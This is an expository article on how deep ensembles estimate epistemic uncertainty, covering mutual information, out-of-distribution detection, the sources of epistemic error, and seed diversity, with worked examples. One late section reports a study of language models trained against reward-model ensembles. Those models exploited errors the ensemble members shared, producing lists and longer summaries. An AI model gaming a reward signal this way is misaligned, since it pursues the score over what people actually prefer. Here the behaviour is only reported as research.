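# Sources of epistemic uncertainty in ensembles, and credal sets as predictions

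## What epistemic uncertainty is and how an ensemble measures it

In machine learning, epistemic uncertainty is the part of a prediction's uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge and that more information could reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, so it remains even when the true probabilities are known. Both kinds occur when a model reads medical scans. Some scans are ambiguous, and more training data won't make them less so. Others come from a type of scanner that was absent from the training data, and a few thousand examples from that scanner might well reduce the uncertainty.

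The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty in neural networks is to train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same task and measure how much their predictions differ. More recent methods turn these predictions into a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions that are all considered plausible. If the networks don't disagree where they should, a credal set made from their predictions will also be too small.

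### What one probability vector leaves out

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes. For each input, a neural network computes one raw score per class, and a final step called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. With three classes A, B and C, the output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) reads as a 70% chance of A, 20% of B and 10% of C. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct class. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. This is a decent reason to read the output as an estimate of how often each class occurs among inputs like this one.

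The vector doesn't show how well founded that estimate is. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with two questions: whether a coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would assign probability one half to each answer in both cases. A dictionary would settle the second question but not the first.

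The same thing happens with coins alone. Let α be the chance that a particular coin lands heads. One observer knows that α is exactly 1/2. Another knows nothing about α and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. To predict the next toss, the second observer averages α over all those values, which again gives 1/2, so both report (0.5, 0.5). Their predictions differ only once they have evidence. After nine heads in ten tosses, the first observer still reports 1/2, while the second reports 10/12, or about 0.83. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that the distinction may be irrelevant to an agent who has to bet on the next toss immediately. It matters when the agent can decline, wait or collect more data.

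The user of a single network cannot tell which of the two observers it resembles, and on unfamiliar input its probability vector can be badly misleading. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, and it gave its top class an average probability of 91%. They attribute such high probabilities to the exponential function in softmax, which turns small differences between raw scores into large differences between probabilities.

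Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on the setting. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when the model is given one feature of each object, but separate completely when it is given a second. With one feature, the uncertainty in the overlap is aleatoric, and more examples will not reduce it. Adding the second feature removes it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore call the distinction a modelling convention rather than an intrinsic property of the data. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for given inputs and a given class of models. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty.

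### The deep ensemble

A Bayesian neural network represents epistemic uncertainty with a probability distribution over its weights. It updates this distribution on the training data and averages predictions over the result. Exact computation is infeasible for networks of useful size, and the approximations complicate training. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed deep ensembles as a much simpler alternative in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*.

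The original deep ensemble recipe trains M copies of one network architecture, with M = 5 as the default. Each copy starts from its own random weights and trains separately on the whole training set, with the same loss but with the examples in a different random order. At test time, the ensemble's prediction is the unweighted average of the M networks' probability vectors. The recipe also had an optional step, adversarial training, which adds copies of the training examples that are slightly altered to increase the loss. This helped on some datasets but not on others, and most descriptions of deep ensembles now leave it out.

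Ensembles of decision trees had often used bagging, which trains each member on N examples drawn at random, with replacement, from a training set of N. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their networks perform worse, and that random initial weights and shuffled data gave enough variety without it. A standard deep ensemble therefore trains every member on the same examples. Members differ only through training randomness: the initial weights, the order of the data, and any random augmentation, such as cropping or flipping images. In practice, a random seed, one number set at the start of the run, controls all of these.

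Deep ensembles predict better than single networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the top-ranked class was wrong for 22.2% of images with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. The negative log-likelihood, a score that also penalizes misplaced confidence, fell from 0.959 to 0.809 and then to 0.789. Five networks were enough for most of the gain. A decade later, Gillis and Trappenberg still consider deep ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty estimates, though an ensemble of M networks needs M times the training and M times the computation per prediction.

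### From disagreement to a number

Averaging the members' vectors gives back a single vector, with all the limits of a single vector. To measure epistemic uncertainty one has to go back to the members and ask how far apart they were. The usual measure builds on entropy, which describes how spread out one distribution is:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of class k. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ K, when K classes share it equally; for three classes that is 1.58 bits. Write pₘ for the vector of member m and p̄ for the average over members. The mutual information of the ensemble is then

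MI = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

or, in words, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. The first term stands for total uncertainty. The second stands for aleatoric uncertainty, on the reasoning that within any one member the weights are fixed and only the outcome remains open. What is left over counts as epistemic. The name comes from information theory: as Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain, the quantity is the amount that one would learn about the weights by finding out the true outcome.

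Suppose that three members look at the same input.

| | A | B | C | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.16 |
| Member 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| Member 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 1.36 |

The members' entropies average 1.27 bits, and the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1.36 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.09 bits. All three members rank A first and disagree only about second place. By this measure, about 93% of the ensemble's uncertainty is aleatoric.

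At one extreme, all three members make the same prediction, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The average is the same uniform vector, so its entropy and the members' average entropy are both 1.58 bits, and the mutual information is zero. At the other extreme, one member assigns probability 1 to A, another to B and the third to C. The average is again uniform, but each member has zero entropy, so the mutual information is 1.58 bits. A user who saw only the averaged prediction could not tell these cases apart.

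Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define disagreement slightly differently, as the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from each member to the average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The sum divided by M equals the mutual information. In the example, the three divergences are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.13 bits, which average 0.09. The largest is member 3's, the only member that gives C a substantial probability.

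Mutual information measures how much the members' predictions differ, and its formula does not include the true probabilities. If all three members predicted (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) when the true probabilities were (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the mutual information would be zero. It is therefore a good measure of epistemic uncertainty only to the extent that this uncertainty makes the predictions differ.

### Testing a quantity that nobody can observe

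Checking an estimate of epistemic uncertainty directly would require the true class probabilities for each input, but an ordinary dataset gives only one label per input. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues noted this problem when they introduced the deep ensemble, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) still start from it in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*. Researchers therefore test whether the uncertainty score helps with a task where a good score should help. Two such tasks are the most common, and both are open to doubt as substitutes for a direct check.

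In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a model is trained on one kind of data and then shown a mixture of familiar inputs and OOD inputs, which differ in kind from the training data. For example, a model trained to recognise animals and vehicles might be shown photographs of house numbers. The model should be more uncertain about the OOD inputs. The usual score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged as the flagging threshold varies. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret this area as the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

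If three familiar inputs have scores of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30 bits, and three foreign ones have 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40, the foreign input scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 78%. Only the ranking of the scores affects the AUROC. The digit classifier gave the noise images 91% confidence, but it gave real digits even more, so the noise was still fairly easy to detect. Using only the top probability of a single network as the score, Hendrycks and Gimpel reached an AUROC of 90% on that noise and 85% on typeset letters, which is a respectable baseline for an ensemble to beat.

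Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also ran the digits-and-letters test on their ensembles. As they added members, the entropy of the averaged prediction on letters rose much faster than under Monte Carlo dropout, which gets varied predictions from one network by randomly switching off units. The ensemble's members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like the digit 1. They plotted the entropy of the average, which measures total uncertainty, rather than the mutual information, which isolates the part that comes from disagreement.

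In selective classification, the other task, the model may decline to answer. It ranks the test cases by uncertainty, passes the most uncertain ones to a human expert and answers the rest. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to set the cut-off: answer as many cases as possible within an error rate the user will tolerate, or fix the share of cases to answer and minimise the error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, used the first method on ImageNet. They guaranteed, with 99.9% probability, that the correct class would be missing from the model's top five in only 2% of the answered cases, while the model still answered almost 60% of all cases.

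Researchers use accuracy-rejection curves to compare uncertainty scores without choosing a cut-off. *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2009) proposed them with health care in mind. The curve plots accuracy on the remaining cases against the share of cases rejected. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 cases right. If the ten most uncertain cases include six of its ten mistakes, rejecting them leaves 86 correct answers out of 90, and accuracy rises to 95.6%. Rejecting ten cases at random would leave accuracy at about 90%, so a useless score gives a flat curve. The area under it summarizes the curve in one number.

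OOD detection separates uncertainty scores more clearly than selective classification does. Wang and colleagues computed six measures of epistemic uncertainty from the same predictions, for six kinds of model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Averaged over the models, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve ranged only from 0.976 to 0.982. In OOD detection against house-number photographs, the AUROC ranged from 77% to 83%, with mutual information lowest. They attribute the narrow spread in selective classification to the models' high accuracy before they reject anything, which leaves little room for improvement, and to different scores often rejecting much the same cases.

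A good result on either test shows that the members disagree more where trouble is more likely, but not why they disagree. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) argue that disagreement between differently initialised networks mainly reflects how sensitive training is to its own randomness, and reveals little about more substantive kinds of ignorance. This is a natural worry, since the members of a deep ensemble share their architecture, loss and training examples. If they differ only by random seed, it is unclear what their disagreement measures.

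## The sources of epistemic uncertainty

An ensemble whose members differ only by random seed can reveal only errors that change with the seed. To see how much it misses, we have to split the gap between a trained model's prediction and the truth by cause.

### The gap between a trained model and the truth

Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, split the gap into three parts. They compare four predictions for the same input:

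- f, the best prediction anyone could make from this input, knowing the true probabilities;
- b, the prediction of the best model in the chosen class, for example the best possible setting of the weights in one network architecture;
- d, the prediction of the model in that class that fits the training data best;
- t, the prediction of the network that a training run actually produced.

The total epistemic error is t − f. Inserting b and d gives

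t − f = (b − f) + (d − b) + (t − d)

Model uncertainty, b − f, is the error that remains even with the best model in the class. Data variability, d − b, arises because the training set is a finite sample, and a different sample would have a different best fit. Procedural variability, t − d, arises because training doesn't reach the best fit exactly, and where it ends up depends on randomness in training.

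If f = 10, b = 9, d = 9.6 and t = 9.3, then model uncertainty is −1, data variability is +0.6 and procedural variability is −0.3, for a total error of −0.7. Parts with opposite signs can cancel, so a small total error does not imply that every part is small.

For a real neural network nobody knows f, b or d. What one can study, at least in principle, is how t changes when the whole process runs again with new data and a new seed. Its variance has two components:

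Var(t) = Var_data(E_seed[t]) + E_data[Var_seed(t)]

Here E_seed[t] is the average prediction over all seeds for one training set. The data component is the variance of this average over training sets. The procedural component is the variance of the prediction over seeds for one training set, averaged over training sets. Model uncertainty does not appear in the formula, because b − f is the same in every repeat.

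Averaging the m networks of a deep ensemble therefore shrinks the procedural component to 1/m of its size and leaves the data component unchanged. If the data component is 4 and the procedural component is 5, one network has a variance of 9, an ensemble of five has a variance of 5, and no ensemble trained on the same data has a variance below 4. Huang and colleagues conclude that effort should go into training where the procedural component dominates, and into collecting data where the data component dominates.

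The 2021 argument depends on the assumption that the average of t − d is the same for every training set, which an author's note added in June 2023 describes as too restrictive. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2023) therefore redefines d as the average of infinitely many networks trained on the same data, and b as the limit of that average as the data grow without bound.

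For very wide networks, a single extra network is provably enough to compute the average over infinitely many networks trained from different random starting weights. The extra network starts from the same weights as the original but trains on artificial labels. These labels are the average output of untrained networks, which is zero under a common way of drawing the weights. The extra network's prediction for a new input comes from the starting weights, so subtracting it from the original prediction removes the procedural part. The proof assumes idealised training, in which the starting weights are the only source of randomness. Even then, the corrected prediction depends on which examples were in the training set.

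### Five sources

The 2023 definitions have no separate category for an error that all networks share because training limits what they learn. Such an error counts as data variability if more data would remove it, and as model uncertainty otherwise. Jiménez and colleagues treat it as a separate source, which they call estimation bias. They also add distributional uncertainty, which comes from a difference between training and test data. The other three of their five sources are approximation error (error due to the limits of the model class), data uncertainty and procedural uncertainty.

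Their formulas start from the expected loss L. Let p be the true distribution of the outcome for an input, p̂ the prediction of one trained model, and p̄ the average of p̂ over all training sets of the same size and all seeds. (For losses other than squared error, this is a generalised average that fits the loss.) D(p, q) is the extra loss from predicting q when p is true. Then, averaged over training sets and seeds,

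E[L(p̂)] = H(p) + D(p, p̄) + E[D(p̄, p̂)]

H(p) is the aleatoric uncertainty, the loss that remains with a perfect prediction. D(p, p̄) is the bias, the distance from the truth to the average model. E[D(p̄, p̂)] is the variance, the spread of individual models around their average, and it divides into a data and a procedural component as before. The bias divides too. If p* is the best model in the class, then, averaged over inputs,

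D(p, p̄) = [L(p*) − L(p)] + [L(p̄) − L(p*)]

where L(p*) − L(p) is the approximation error and L(p̄) − L(p*) the estimation bias. Distributional uncertainty has no term in these formulas, since every average in them runs over the distribution that supplied the training data.

Estimation bias comes from finite data and from regularisation, which covers techniques such as weight decay, dropout and early stopping that keep a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Jiménez and colleagues think estimation bias deserves more attention than approximation error, which they expect to vanish for networks flexible enough to represent almost any function. Regularisation lowers variance by making models less sensitive to the peculiarities of their training set, but it also raises bias. Stronger regularisation can therefore reduce the measured epistemic uncertainty while moving every prediction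 further from the truth.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

A small example shows how models can agree completely and still be wrong. Let the truth be y = x², with no noise. The training inputs are spread uniformly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the model is a straight line fitted by least squares. With unlimited data, every run finds the same line:

y = x − 1/6

Between 0 and 1 this is a tolerable fit, with a maximum error of 1/6, or about 0.17, at the two ends. At x = 2 every run predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4, so the error is 2.17 even though the runs agree exactly.

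Data uncertainty is zero here because the data are unlimited, and procedural uncertainty is zero because least squares has a single solution that every run reaches. The remaining error on the training range is approximation error, with an average squared error of 1/180, or 0.0056. Regularisation could add estimation bias. If it shrank the slope from 1 to 0.8 in every run, the average squared error would rise by 0.0033, and all runs would still make the same predictions.

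Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) show in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that, under standard conditions, a model of the wrong form still converges as data accumulate, to the member of its class closest to the truth on the training distribution. As in the example, more data then makes the models more alike without making them correct.

With little data, the lines would differ, but not by enough to reach the true value. A line through two training points, at x = u and x = v, predicts 4 − (2 − u)(2 − v) at x = 2. Since u and v lie between 0 and 1, this prediction is never more than 3. The same limit holds for larger training sets, because a least-squares line is a weighted average of the lines through pairs of points. The range of predictions from all possible samples in this interval would therefore still exclude the true value.

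The large error at x = 2 requires both the wrong model class and the shift, which magnifies a small approximation error. A quadratic model fitted to the same data would recover x² exactly and have no error at x = 2. A straight line fitted to inputs between 0 and 2 would be off by only 0.67 there.

### What existing methods miss

Jiménez and colleagues argue that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete because they leave out bias and capture only part of the variance.

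Their argument about bias concerns networks that predict a number together with the variance of the noise around it. On average, such a network learns

predicted variance = true noise variance + (true mean − predicted mean)²

An error in the mean thus looks like noise. If a second output learned the variance around the straight line above, it would predict a noise variance of about 0.028 at x = 0, even though the data has no noise. In an ensemble, the average predicted variance counts as aleatoric uncertainty, so a bias shared by the members inflates the aleatoric estimate and leaves the epistemic estimate low.

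One test of this used artificial data, generated from the function y = sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) plus noise of variance x⁴. Near x = 0 the curve oscillates fast and has almost no noise, while for larger x it is smooth and noisy. An ensemble of ten small networks failed to fit the oscillations. Its members made similar predictions there, and their noise estimates included the error from their poor fit.

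The artificial data also let them measure the full variance directly. They drew 20 new training sets, trained 10 networks with different seeds on each, and took the variance over all 200 networks as a reference.

| Training examples | Variance across ensemble members | Reference variance | Ensemble's average deviation from the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.041 | 0.147 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.013 | 0.100 |

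With 100 examples, the ensemble's variance was about a sixth of the reference variance, and with 500 it was about a third. Jiménez and colleagues add that the bias is often larger than the epistemic estimate. They compare a deviation with a variance, which have different units, but their conclusion still holds when the deviation is squared. The average deviation of 0.147 squared is 0.022, three times the ensemble's variance, and the average squared deviation must be at least that large.

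They attribute the gap in variance to deep ensembles capturing procedural uncertainty but missing data uncertainty. In this experiment, that probably explains only part of the gap. They also found that procedural uncertainty exceeded data uncertainty at almost every point, so more than half of the 0.041 should be procedural, and an ensemble that captured it would have had a variance over 0.02. The set-up may account for some of the difference, since the reference networks trained for 500 passes over the data and the settings listed for the ensemble include runs of 50 and 250.

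A second experiment supports the explanation better. Jiménez and colleagues divided 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 separate training sets and trained five networks on each to predict the logarithm of trip duration. The gaps they report imply a reference variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 was procedural. An ensemble trained on 1% of the trips gave an estimate of 0.0083, which is close to the procedural part and about two thirds of the total. It underestimated the total for 70% to 80% of the trips. The data component made up only about a quarter of the variance, so omitting it lowered the estimate less than the artificial example would suggest. The proportions also depend on the experiment's design, because larger training sets would have made the data component smaller.

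They recommend reading epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately on held-out data. The first recommendation suits ensembles but not every method. On the artificial data with 100 examples, two approximations to a Bayesian neural network, the Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, gave variances of 4.211 and 2.131, far above the reference of 0.041. Held-out data are also limited, because they usually come from the same distribution as the training data. In the straight-line example, they would reveal the errors of up to 0.17 between 0 and 1 but not the error of 2.17 at x = 2.

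### Is distribution shift a third category?

Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty from distribution shift is epistemic. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) treats it as a third category, called distributional uncertainty, alongside data uncertainty (their term for aleatoric uncertainty) and model uncertainty (uncertainty about the network's weights). They call an ambiguous input a "known-unknown", because the model can confidently identify it as hard, and an input unlike the training data an "unknown-unknown". They want to separate the categories because each calls for a different response. In active learning, for instance, where a system chooses which examples people should label next, distributional uncertainty would indicate a need for training data from the new distribution.

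They express the three categories as three factors in one formula:

P(class | x, data) = ∫∫ P(class | μ) p(μ | x, θ) p(θ | data) dμ dθ

Here θ stands for the weights and μ for a vector of class probabilities. P(class | μ) represents the aleatoric uncertainty, p(θ | data) the uncertainty about the weights, and the middle factor, p(μ | x, θ), the distributional uncertainty. An ordinary classifier with fixed weights gives exactly one μ for each input, but the middle factor allows a distribution over μ even when the weights are fixed.

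A Prior Network directly outputs a distribution over class-probability vectors. With three classes, this distribution should concentrate near (1, 0, 0) for a clear example of the first class and near (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for an ambiguous one. For a foreign input, it should spread evenly over all possible vectors. The ambiguous and foreign inputs then have the same average prediction, but their full distributions differ. The network needs foreign examples during training, with the even spread as their target, so which inputs it treats as unfamiliar depends on the examples the developers choose.

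The case for treating distributional uncertainty as a separate category is weaker than it looks from the formula. Malinin and Gales acknowledge that the Bayesian framework counts it as part of model uncertainty. In practice, they also use a single setting of the weights, which removes the factor p(θ | data). An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, objected that the paper therefore contained no model uncertainty and that it introduced several confusing terms for what seemed to be the same thing. A year later, Malinin and Gales (2019) merged the terms in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*. They use the term "knowledge uncertainty", give epistemic and distributional uncertainty as other names for it, and measure it by mutual information.

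Recent work on credal sets mostly treats possible distribution shift as a source of epistemic uncertainty. Wang and colleagues take this view and train each ensemble member for a different degree of shift. According to *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026), a proper credal predictor should enlarge its sets under shift because it can no longer predict as accurately.

Distributional uncertainty is epistemic because more information can reduce it, as with the unfamiliar scanner. But that information has to come from outside the training distribution, and more data from the old scanners cannot replace it. This is a good reason to list distributional uncertainty as a separate source of epistemic uncertainty.

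### Are two categories enough?

Gruber and colleagues, writing as statisticians, object more generally to dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the outcome for given inputs and epistemic uncertainty as everything else. Like Hüllermeier and Waegeman, they conclude that the boundary between the two depends on which features the data contain.

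One case Gruber and colleagues consider is the omitted variable, a feature that affects the outcome but is missing from the data. Suppose that patients belong to two equally common groups, whose outcomes average 2 and 8, with a variance of 1 within each group. If a model receives the group as an input, the remaining variance is 1. Without that input, its best prediction is 5 for everyone, and the variance rises to 10. The additional 9 is the average squared error from ignoring the group. Gruber and colleagues reject the common view that flexible networks make model uncertainty negligible, because a network can only learn the relationship between the variables it receives.

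Errors in the labels cause a different problem. With two classes, a model trained on imperfect labels learns

P(label 1) = P(truth 1) + P(false 1) − P(false 0)

for each input. Let the true probability be 0.9, and let annotators mislabel 10% of the cases of either class at random. The share of false ones is 0.01 and the share of false zeros is 0.09, so the model learns 0.82. The errors are perfectly random and still produce a bias, which a larger training set with the same errors would not remove. Every member of an ensemble would learn the same wrong number. Data that are missing for a reason can bias a model in a similar way, because the model learns only from the cases that people managed to record.

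A model can also be used under different conditions from those it was trained in. Gruber and colleagues describe the task of assigning standard occupation codes to job descriptions. Experts from different institutes agreed on the code in only 57% of cases, while experts within the same institute agreed in about 71% or 84%, depending on the institute. A model trained on one institute's codes would therefore reproduce that institute's coding habits when used at another, even if the job descriptions were of the same kind.

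They also deny that total uncertainty is always the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. In linear regression, for example, both parts contribute to the width of a prediction interval, but under a common square root, so their contributions are not additive. The corresponding variances do add, as do noise, variance and squared bias under squared error. The objection therefore applies only to some measures of uncertainty.

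Their examples make a stronger case against treating epistemic uncertainty as one quantity than against the two categories themselves. Several fit the list of five sources. For instance, label errors and differences between institutes can count as distributional uncertainty, since the training labels follow a different distribution from the answers users want. The omitted variable is harder to place, because its category depends on which features one takes as given.

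### What would reveal each source

An ensemble can reveal a source of uncertainty only if its members differ in something that the source depends on, and even that may not be enough. In the straight-line example, new training sets change the prediction at x = 2 but never raise it above 3. A line fitted only to the upper half of the training range predicts 2.46 at x = 2 instead of 1.83, so members that weight the training data differently would at least give different predictions.

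| Source | What would have to vary to reveal it | Does a new seed vary it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | The class of models, for example the architecture or the input features | No |
| Estimation bias | The strength of regularisation, the length of training or the amount of data | No |
| Data uncertainty | The training examples, drawn afresh from the same distribution | No, it only reorders or augments the same examples |
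| Procedural uncertainty | The initial weights, the order of the data and the random augmentation | Yes |
| Distributional uncertainty | The assumed distribution of the test data | No |

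## What changing the random seed reveals and what it misses

A new seed changes only the procedural part of the error, but that part can be large, and it often grows on inputs where the training data do not determine the answer. Disagreement between seeds therefore carries information about unfamiliar inputs, though less when the ensemble members share a pretrained network.

### Different seeds, different functions

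Many settings of a neural network's weights fit the training data about equally well. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) tested whether networks that start from different random weights learn to make different predictions, or the same predictions with different weights. They trained three kinds of image-recognition network on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and compared separate runs with snapshots from different points of a single run. Snapshots from one run mostly agreed on the labels, while separate runs disagreed much more often. The separate runs' weight vectors were also nearly at right angles to each other, as two random vectors would be.

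Fort and colleagues also made variants of a single trained network, for example by switching off random units or by drawing new weights from a normal distribution fitted to the weights from the last stages of training. Some variants had quite different weights but made similar predictions. On photographs of house numbers, which CIFAR-10 does not contain, the summed Kullback–Leibler divergence from the average prediction was 0.384 for separate runs, 0.153 for snapshots of one run and 0.034 for draws from the simplest normal distribution. This difference helps explain why deep ensembles often do better than approximate Bayesian networks, many of which cover only the area around one solution.

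Fort and colleagues varied the initial weights and the order of the data separately. Both produced disagreement between runs, and the initial weights produced more. With both fixed, predictions still differed between runs on graphics processors but were identical on Google's TPU chips.

They also worked out how often two networks would disagree if their errors were independent. For networks with accuracies a and b on a task with C classes, the share of inputs with different labels would be

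a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) + (1 − a)(1 − b)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

The first two terms cover inputs that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. The last covers inputs on which both are wrong but choose different classes. Two networks with 90% accuracy on ten classes would disagree on 18.9% of inputs if their errors were independent. Separately trained networks disagreed less than this, so their errors overlapped more than chance would produce, even though their weights had almost nothing in common.

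### Equal test scores, different behaviour under shift

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The choice among these models is arbitrary, which matters if they behave differently on data from other distributions.

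Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, on ImageNet, all from the same pretrained weights. Within each group, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the ResNet-50 runs averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. On photographs with altered contrast, the BiT runs averaged 46.2% with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. A run's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor guide to its accuracy on corrupted ones, since the confidence intervals for the correlations all included zero.

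The same study includes a medical test similar to the case of the unfamiliar scanner. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in their random initialisation at fine-tuning. Their AUROC for telling diseased from healthy eyes varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set (p = 0.007, after allowing for the smaller number of images). Two of the networks gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed clearly on the new type. Disagreement between seeds can therefore increase under a distribution shift, even though changing the seed does not change the assumptions about the test data built into each member. A similar test on photographs of skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Only one of the four skin types tested showed more variation between networks than sampling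 noise would easily explain (p = 0.03), and D'Amour and colleagues call that result exploratory.

### How often members make the same mistake

D'Amour and colleagues also report how often pairs of runs disagree on ImageNet and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows familiar objects in varied positions and settings. Two runs agree when both are right or both choose the same wrong class. On average, both are right no more often than a single run is, so the share of images on which they choose the same wrong class is at least the rate of agreement minus the accuracy.

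| Network | Test set | Average accuracy | Two runs disagree | Two runs choose the same wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 75.9% | 16.0% | at least 8.1% |
| ResNet-50 | ObjectNet | 25.9% | 50.9% | at least 23.2% |
| BiT | ImageNet | 86.2% | 6.4% | at least 7.4% |
| BiT | ObjectNet | 52.0% | 25.3% | at least 22.7% |

Disagreement rises sharply on ObjectNet, as one would hope. But two BiT runs also predict the same wrong class on more than a fifth of the images, or almost half of each run's errors. Their probabilities on those images may still differ.

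Disagreement between members may also add less to their individual uncertainty estimates than it seems to. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, studied ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, each with five members. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 − Σₖ pₖ², which is zero when one class has all the probability. The uncertainty of the averaged prediction is then the average uncertainty of the members plus the variance between them. The variance was higher on shifted photographs than on familiar ones, but it was nearly the same when they compared shifted and familiar photographs with equal average member uncertainty.

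If the variance measured unfamiliarity separately from ambiguity, it should have been higher on the shifted photographs in that comparison too. The researchers did see this behavior with exact Bayesian inference on a simpler model. They therefore advise caution in using ensembles to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. However, the shifted photographs all belonged to the training classes, so the result may not extend to inputs from outside those classes.

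### Members that share a pretrained network

When developers fine-tune a pretrained network several times, the ensemble members share most of their training. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of this sharing in *Helping or Herding?* with reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, up to three billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size, with similar accuracy on held-out data.

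In one task, a language model wrote several summaries of a Reddit post, and the reward models chose the best. A larger reward model then judged whether the chosen summary was better than one the language model wrote without this selection. The chosen summary won in 85.3% of cases with a single reward model, 87.3% with the average of five that shared their pretraining, and 90% with the average of five that had different pretraining seeds. The judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it judged, but the ensemble with different pretraining seeds was also significantly better at this task when a separate language model was the judge. On dialogue, that second judge's ratings showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble.

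The pretraining seed affected both the starting weights and which texts each model saw, because no run went through the whole text collection. Part of the ensemble's gain may therefore come from differences in data, so the gain may not measure the effect of training randomness alone.

Even with different pretraining seeds, the ensemble members shared some errors. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models to get high scores from the ensembles, which rewards answers that the whole ensemble overrates. After training, about half of the dialogue answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. The members all gave higher scores to outputs with these features, so averaging their scores did not prevent the changes.

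*How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes how networks with different starting weights reliably end in different basins, which are regions of low loss separated by higher loss. Runs that share their early training and differ only afterwards, in data order and augmentation, can end in the same basin, where mixing their weights does little harm. Members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model share all of their pretraining, which may explain why their predictions disagree less.

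### Do larger networks disagree less?

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes another way for disagreement to disappear. Suppose that one divides 24 networks into groups, averages the predictions within each group and then measures the mutual information between the groups. The disagreement among all 24 networks has two parts:

total disagreement = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

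As the groups grow, their averages become more alike, and the first part tends to zero. The individual networks still differ as much as before, but comparing the groups no longer reveals it. Kirsch tested this by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, the mutual information on house-number photographs fell and OOD detection became modestly worse.

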